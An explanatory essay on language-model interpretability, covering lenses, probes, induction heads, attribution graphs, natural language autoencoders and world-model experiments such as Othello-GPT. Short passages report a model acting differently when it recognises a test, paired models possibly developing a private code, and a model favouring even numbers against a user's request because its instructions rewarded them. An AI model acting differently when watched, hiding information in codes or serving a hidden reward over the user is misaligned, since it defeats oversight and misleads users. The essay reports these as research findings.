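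The retraining suggests that facts are hard to trace because many of them don't depend on any particular sentence. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the tested facts right, and the model trained without those sentences still got about 400 of those. The filters may have missed some sentences, and a model can do well on a multiple-choice test by favoring common answers, but these don't seem to explain the whole result.

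Retraining a model without a certain kind of text can show that this kind of text mattered. A model retrained without sentences that use words like "anymore" correctly had 54% accuracy on such words, down from 86% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. For single outputs of large models, however, it is still mostly true that nobody knows which text mattered. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call this "a fundamental open problem".

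### Explaining the computation

The phrase "black box" fits a language model best when it means that nobody can explain the computation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei compares training to growing a plant, where people set the conditions but not the exact structure.

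*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, similarly states that people specify how models learn but not what the models learn, and that nobody understands how the resulting models work.

One talk asked who fully understands modern AI and answered that AIs are black boxes and nobody does. Henry agrees that nobody does, but he doesn't think this makes them black boxes, because something can be inspected without being fully understood. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from Goodfire, a company that works on the problem, also argues that the information isn't hidden. It says that the ability to run unlimited experiments should make models easier to understand than living things, though success isn't guaranteed.

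All of this is consistent with Amodei's statement that anyone looking inside a model sees "vast matrices of billions of numbers". He also expected reliable ways to diagnose most problems in models within five to ten years. The two sides mostly agree about the facts but disagree about what to call them.

A useful explanation of a network's output is short enough to follow and also predicts what the network will do in new cases. "The network finds the state and then looks up its capital" would be a useful explanation of how it gets "Austin" from the Dallas prompt, if it were true. A complete list of the arithmetic doesn't meet either condition. Llama 3 8B uses about 15 billion operations per token, so a person reading one per second would need about 475 years to finish. That person would then know how the network got "Austin", but not what it would do with a prompt about Chicago.

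The individual numbers are hard to turn into statements like that because most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mostly mean something only in combination. Henry mentions the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons scientists mapped completely in the 1980s and still argue about. The worm shows that a complete map can leave a lot unexplained, though the comparison is imperfect because a network's weights give the strength of each connection and a wiring diagram doesn't.

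Fortune (2025) reports that some AI experts dismiss the problem because human minds are often inscrutable too, and people depend on one another anyway. But people have long experience of how other people behave, and much less of how a new model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Behavioural tests can fill part of that gap, but as Henry concedes, they prove little if a model can recognise a test and act differently during it.

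## How can a prediction be traced inside the network?

A model that completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin" might first find the state, Texas, and then its capital. Or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to examine the activations between the first and last layers, and change them to see how the answer changes.

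### The logit lens

The simplest method, the logit lens, dates from 2020. It takes the network's final step, from vector to probabilities, and applies it to the residual stream at a middle layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. In the three-token example from earlier, the final vector was (2, 1). Suppose the vector at a middle layer was (1, −1) and later blocks added (1, 2). Leaving out normalisation, the lens gives:

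| Layer | Vector | Austin | Dallas | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (1, −1) | 0.348 | 0.574 | 0.078 |
| Last | (2, 1) | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |

At the middle layer the leading token is still "Dallas", so the later blocks must have moved "Austin" to the top.

This can work because each block adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a direction that means "Austin" at the end often means something similar a few layers earlier, but often doesn't in layers further back. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, trains a separate linear map for each layer so its readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It gave sensible predictions at much earlier layers. But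 the maps are trained to match the final prediction, not to show the steps before it, and in later tests they tended to show the output too early instead of those steps.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, reports those tests and introduces a different correction. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change at a middle layer would affect the final vector, on average over many texts:

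$$J_\ell = \underset{s \ge t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial r_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $r_s$ is the final vector at position $s$. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of slopes with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors. The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position $t$ in them, and every position $s$ from $t$ onward. Later positions count because the network may compute a concept now and use it several words later. The readout is then

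$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

With $J_\ell$ equal to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

Take the middle vector (1, −1) again. Suppose that, on average, raising its first number by 0.01 raises both final numbers by 0.01, and raising its second number by 0.01 lowers the first final number by 0.01 and leaves the other unchanged. The columns of $J_\ell$ are then (1, 1) and (−1, 0), so $J_\ell h_\ell$ is (2, 1). The Jacobian lens therefore gives "Austin" for this vector, whereas the logit lens gave "Dallas".

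In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. In the middle layers they show concepts related to the task, and in the last few they switch to the next token. In one test, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top readout was "orange" across a range of layers and "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers.

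The middle layers can also show steps of a calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The intermediate results 21 and 42 don't appear in the prompt or the answer, but 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42 a few layers later, and 49 only near the end.

The lens misses a lot. It has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens to write. The roughly 25 directions active at a typical position account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The noise in the early layers could mean that these layers contain no such concepts or that the lens can't read them.

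### Probes and interventions

If researchers already know which property they are looking for, they can train a probe to read it. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that takes activations as input:

$$\hat{c} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers collect activations from texts where they know the property $c$, and fit $w$ and $b$ so that the estimate $\hat{c}$ is close to $c$. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, using activations from Claude 3.5 Haiku to estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Their probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the count.

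A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Testing that takes an intervention. Suppose a residual stream vector is (5, 1, 2), the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0). Swapping the two amounts gives (1, 5, 2), which leaves the third number alone. The network then runs its remaining layers on the changed vector. (Real directions are not at right angles, so the calculation first has to separate their overlapping contributions.)

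The Jacobian lens experiments included this swap on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the middle-layer readouts. Swapping it for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

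The "spider" direction might contain some of the direction for "8", so swapping it could change the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the answer.

Another experiment shows that a readout can be misleading without an intervention, because the same readout may be a cause of one output but not another. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When the task was to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

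The size of a component is also a poor guide to how much it affects the answer. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built probes for the unstated step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all such steps. They split each probe into a part made of lens directions, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variation, and the remainder. Swapping the smaller part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the larger part.

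The next section describes the same pair of tests on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

### Induction heads

Lenses and probes show what the network has computed at a given point, but not how. Induction heads are the best-known case in which researchers also worked out the mechanism. These heads continue repeated patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, they make "B" more likely.

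Take the text "Tovik Marr left early. Later Tovik", with each word and the full stop as one token. The name is invented, so the training text gives no reason to expect "Marr" after "Tovik". Two attention heads in different layers produce the prediction:

1. At "Marr", a previous-token head gives most of its weight to the token just before, "Tovik". It adds information to the residual stream at "Marr" that amounts to "the token before me was Tovik".
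2. At the second "Tovik", an induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches keys with this information. The key at "Marr" matches. If its score is 5 and the other six scores are 0, "Marr" gets 96% of the attention weight.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Marr" to the current position, which raises the logit for "Marr".

One layer isn't enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "Marr" and the second "Tovik" share no information until the first head has run. The result resembles a bigram table built from the current context instead of the training corpus, and it works for words that the model has never seen together in training.

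Elhage and colleagues discovered the circuit in two-layer models without feed-forward blocks, where, as Barez and colleagues note, the two kinds of head are sufficient to produce the behaviour. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for induction heads in 34 models of various sizes. They tested each head on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary knowledge of language couldn't help. Induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period, the models suddenly got better at using context, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one of these changes happened at a different time, the timing of the other shifted too.

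Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. They had causal evidence for small models but only correlations for large ones.

Later experiments support the narrower claim that induction heads matter, but that attention is only part of the mechanism, even for copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their predictions of artificial sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small open models it tested, but in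 the smallest, switching off the strongest induction head did less damage than switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer.

Some heads copy meanings instead of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words made of several tokens and also help translate single words. When the researchers removed the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

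### From neurons to features

Finding the induction circuit took a good guess about what to look for. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, are a way to search for a mechanism without one. They need better units than neurons, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. (A later section explains why.)

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the neurons with features. A feature also has an activation and adds a fixed vector to the stream, but training pushes it to be active rarely, and many features turn out to match a recognisable concept such as Texas. The features come from a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the output of the feed-forward blocks. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones:

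$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the features' activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the estimate of the block's real output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

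The first part penalises errors. The second approximately counts the active features, because the tanh function levels off at 1, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, only about a hundred of which are active at any position.

Replacing the neurons with the features gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

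To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error term to the copy wherever the features fail to reproduce the real output, and they hold the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation at their values from the original run. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but they show how much of the computation the features leave out.

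### The attribution graph

Once those quantities are fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the first feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between them. With invented numbers, suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1 × 2 = 2 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.5 from an error term, for a total of 4.5. Without "Texas", the total would be 1.5. If the feature's threshold were 2, it would then switch off.

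The attribution graph contains all these contributions, from the prompt's tokens to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so software removes the least important ones. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes remain, and researchers group similar ones by hand.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

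In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph for its answer, "Austin", has two main branches. In one, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and in the other, features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. Both branches feed into features that promote "Austin".

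The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the branches in Claude itself by pushing groups of features below zero:

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
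| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, they took the California features from a run on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model never read "Oakland" or "California" in the Dallas prompt, so the new answer is strong evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital. Swaps to places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

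The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The description "the network finds the state and then looks up its capital" is therefore true but incomplete, though it does predict the result of the California swap.

### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues write that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This isn't a strict success rate, because they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. They also write that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

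The graphs also leave out half of the attention mechanism, the computation of the attention weights. They include the information that a head moves from "Dallas" to "is", but because they treat the weights as fixed, they don't show why the head attends to "Dallas". An induction head would be hard to understand this way, since most of what it does is find the right token to attend to.

The replacement model may also reach the right answer by a different route from the original model. A cross-layer feature can write directly to much later layers, so the graph can show one step where the original takes several. Interventions help to catch this, but some of their agreement with the graph is automatic because the procedure holds features in the early layers at set values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

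Other groups can check the approach on open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe free software for making such graphs for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and several groups have written their own versions. The Jacobian lens experiments are a further check because they revealed unstated intermediate steps in newer Claude models without using transcoders.

### Counting characters along a curve

Many texts in the training data have lines of limited width, so a model also has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The likely next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit because it needs ten more characters, including its space and full stop. The model gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

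The network isn't given the tokens' lengths, so it has to estimate them. Several heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters since the last line break from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

The researchers averaged the residual stream activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, although the accurate probe from earlier suggests a straight line with higher counts further along. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation. Ten features divide up the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two are active at once.

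A curve makes good use of limited space. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over a huge range of sizes, while giving each count its own dimension would take 150. It also allows the network to compare two counts by rotation, much as rotary position embeddings compare positions. Imagine a simple circle on which each character is a turn of 2 degrees. If the line width is $k$ and the current count is $i$, a head that adds a fixed rotation of 22 degrees could compute the score

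$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (k - i - 11)\big)$$

This is highest when 11 characters remain, whatever the line width. The real heads do something similar with the real curve, lining up each count with a slightly larger line width, so they give more attention to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches.

One such head isn't enough, because in the circle example it gives the same score with 5 characters left as with 17, and one of the real heads also distinguishes this pair poorly. The network uses several heads with different offsets, and their sum distinguishes all the distances that matter. In later layers, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

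To test this, the researchers replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with other values, changing only the six dimensions of the curve in a few early layers. This changed whether the model broke the line. Erasing those dimensions had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break.

Knowing the mechanism also made it possible to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example without changing the line's length drew these heads away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and a line break remained the top prediction after most of them. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code.

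This is one of the most complete accounts of a behaviour in a large model, but it took a lot of work to produce. The researchers first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They used the features to find the right ones, then worked out the geometry by hand. Models also differ in how well they place line breaks. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats part of the study and reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine this skill.

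### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turn an activation into a paragraph of text. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a more restricted form, in this case ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two models, both initially copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the original vector from the description alone.

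Training minimises the squared distance between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description, and $AV$ and $AR$ are the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

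$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Before the main training, both models train on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs without the practice stage did produce garbled text. In the final versions, paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

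The main flaw in the descriptions is invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Such errors were common, and longer training didn't make them rarer. Statements were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning.

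The verbalizer is also a large language model, so in a sense the method explains one black box with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could make its own inferences from an activation and describe something the original model never computed. A linear probe is much less capable of this.

Editing the descriptions provides some evidence that they reflect real causes. The researchers change a few words in a description, run both versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two vectors to the original model's activation. This changed a planned rhyme about half the time. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, although the edit didn't include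 any particular number. The original behaviour was fragile, however, and didn't seem to occur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

Each activation also needs a description of about 500 tokens, so it's impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly use the descriptions to find ideas that they can test in other ways. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question, and they outweighed the features for 92 that came from the tool.

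## What does a model learn by predicting text, and what does it miss?

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that a model can predict text well only if it has learned about the world that produced the text. His best-known example comes from a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive the day after GPT-4 came out (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). In it, a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues ends with the detective announcing the culprit's name. To predict that name, Sutskever said, a model has to work out who did it. When Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, asked him whether prediction could at best match human performance, he replied that predicting well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

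Some early evidence for this comes from a 2017 model, described in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, that Alec Radford of OpenAI trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Because a review's mood helps predict its next characters, the model also learned to distinguish angry reviews from happy ones without being trained to do so.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that a model that predicts the novel well has worked out who did it. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and five suspects. A model that gives each suspect a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.609 on the name, and a model that has solved the case has a loss near zero. Averaged over the whole novel, the difference is only 0.000016 per token, so a model can have an excellent average loss without identifying the murderer.

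Shortcuts can also improve a model's predictions. If the culprit in 60% of mysteries is the suspect who seemed most harmless in the first chapter, a model can give that suspect a probability of 0.6 and each of the other four 0.1. This lowers its average loss on the name from 1.609 to 1.228 without using any clues.

The argument holds in the limit, where the model's probabilities match the true ones everywhere, including on the last page of a mystery. Training also pushes in the right direction, since the gradient for the culprit's logit is −0.8 when the model gives five suspects equal probability. But tokens like the culprit's name are rare, and no real model reaches the limit. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a particular model has learned the process behind its text or a set of shortcuts. The clearest experiments use small artificial worlds, where researchers know exactly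 what there is to learn.

### A board reconstructed from lists of moves

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which colour disc is on a square.

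In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, and its starting weights contained no information that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction in new games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

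Memorising games can't explain this result. In one test, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. The model still made illegal predictions in only 0.02% of cases.

To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe, a small neural network, was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from the network's training rather than from the probe.

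Then they changed the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc, and let the network finish its prediction. If the network used the board, it should now predict the legal moves for the altered position. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and extra moves, compared with 2.68 without the change. For positions that can't occur in any legal game, the averages were 0.06 with the change and 2.59 without it.

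*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the finding to hearing someone outside call out legal moves for a game you are playing, then discovering that they have arranged two kinds of seeds to match your board. The intervention is like moving one seed and hearing the calls change.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explain why a weighted sum couldn't distinguish black from white well using these activations. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A disc that stays black is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single weighted sum can identify its colour on every turn. With "mine", "yours" and "empty" as the categories, a weighted sum was right up to 99.6% of the time. Adding one vector at each layer was enough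 to flip a disc in the network's representation, and this worked about as well as the earlier method.

They also found that the board explains only part of the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. This became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network combines the board with shortcuts.

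In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the board's layout, so the result doesn't depend on one small network.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

The moves in an Othello game determine the board, but most text leaves its source uncertain, so a good predictor has to keep track of several possibilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a theory of optimal prediction to work out what such a predictor should represent.

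One of their examples is a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, one for each step. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can only assign probabilities to the three states. If $\eta$ is this list of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of producing token $x$ and moving from each state to each other state, the best update after reading $x$ is

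$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The bottom line, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the probabilities add up to one again. For this process, the update gives:

| Digits read | Next step is "0", "1", random | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
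| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequences "1, 0" and "0, 1" lead to the same prediction for the next digit but very different predictions for the digit after it. A network that kept only the information needed to predict the next token would treat the two sequences alike.

For the main experiment, they chose a process with three states. When plotted in a triangle, the possible beliefs about its current state form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale. They trained a transformer on the process's output and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the residual stream to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. To check that the fitting itself hadn't produced the pattern, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, and the pattern collapsed to a point. They also fitted the map on 20% of the data and found the fractal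 in the other 80%.

A second process produced two random digits and then a third that depended on whether the first two matched. It has 36 possible belief states, many with the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's activations closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). The final layer alone didn't contain the belief states, so the researchers had to combine all the layers to find them. This makes sense because the final layer only has to produce the next token.

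This is good evidence that next-token training can teach a network more than the next token requires. But the experiment only reads the beliefs out of the network without changing them, so it doesn't show that the network uses them. The method also requires a complete list of hidden states, which nobody has for English.

### Good orbits without Newton's law

Probes and interventions test whether a network contains a structure and uses it for the task it was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network also relies on that structure when it learns something new. They trained the finished model briefly on a small new dataset, then examined its predictions for inputs outside that dataset. A model that has learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to predict forces.

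Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, representing each planet's position as a pair of tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it to output the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true value at 1% of the points, but its predictions at the other points were poor.

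In a larger test, a program searched for the formula that best described the model's forces. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance. The program found five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One of them was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which doesn't include the distance at all. The task itself was possible, because a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample.

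One objection is that a planet's own mass hardly affects its path in these simulations, so the model couldn't have inferred the mass. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and again got a wrong formula.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the tokens. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a token with a random starting vector, so neighbouring positions had nothing in common at first. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, these vectors contained only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that it learned to recover from its own small errors. Then they varied how many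 past positions it could use and measured how well a linear probe could read two kinds of quantity:

| Past positions | Forces ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long context, the network learned something close to Kepler's description, in which each planet moves along an ellipse. With a context of only two positions, it couldn't fit an ellipse and represented forces instead. The long-context version predicted more accurately. The original simulations also left out the pull of planets on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's description was enough to predict the training data.

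I think a network trained to predict learns whatever structure most helps its predictions, which may not be the structure a physicist would want. But Liu and colleagues used probes and didn't repeat the test of learning a new task, so we don't know whether the version with accurate forces would pass it.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. When they trained models further to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. On small new tasks, the models also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because a network can use the board to find legal moves without using it as the basis for everything it learns later. Learning to predict moves also helped a transformer learn to tell which colour had more discs. After further training, it was 95.6% accurate,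 compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

The researchers also gave a small version of the force test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model got the path of a planet and ten force values, and it predicted most of the remaining values poorly. This is weak evidence about what current models can do, because the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are more than a year old.

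### The octopus and the parrot

Some critics argue that no experiment of this kind could show understanding, because text alone doesn't contain meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning.

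They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting how each person will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of the second person. When the first person describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can pass for the second person with a friendly reply like ones it has seen before. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

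The octopus argument has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour, since current chatbots give sensible answers to requests like the one about the bear. A defender can correctly reply that the octopus overheard only two people, while chatbots learn from trillions of tokens that include plenty about bears and weapons. But a defender who says this accepts that text can contain enough information to answer such requests.

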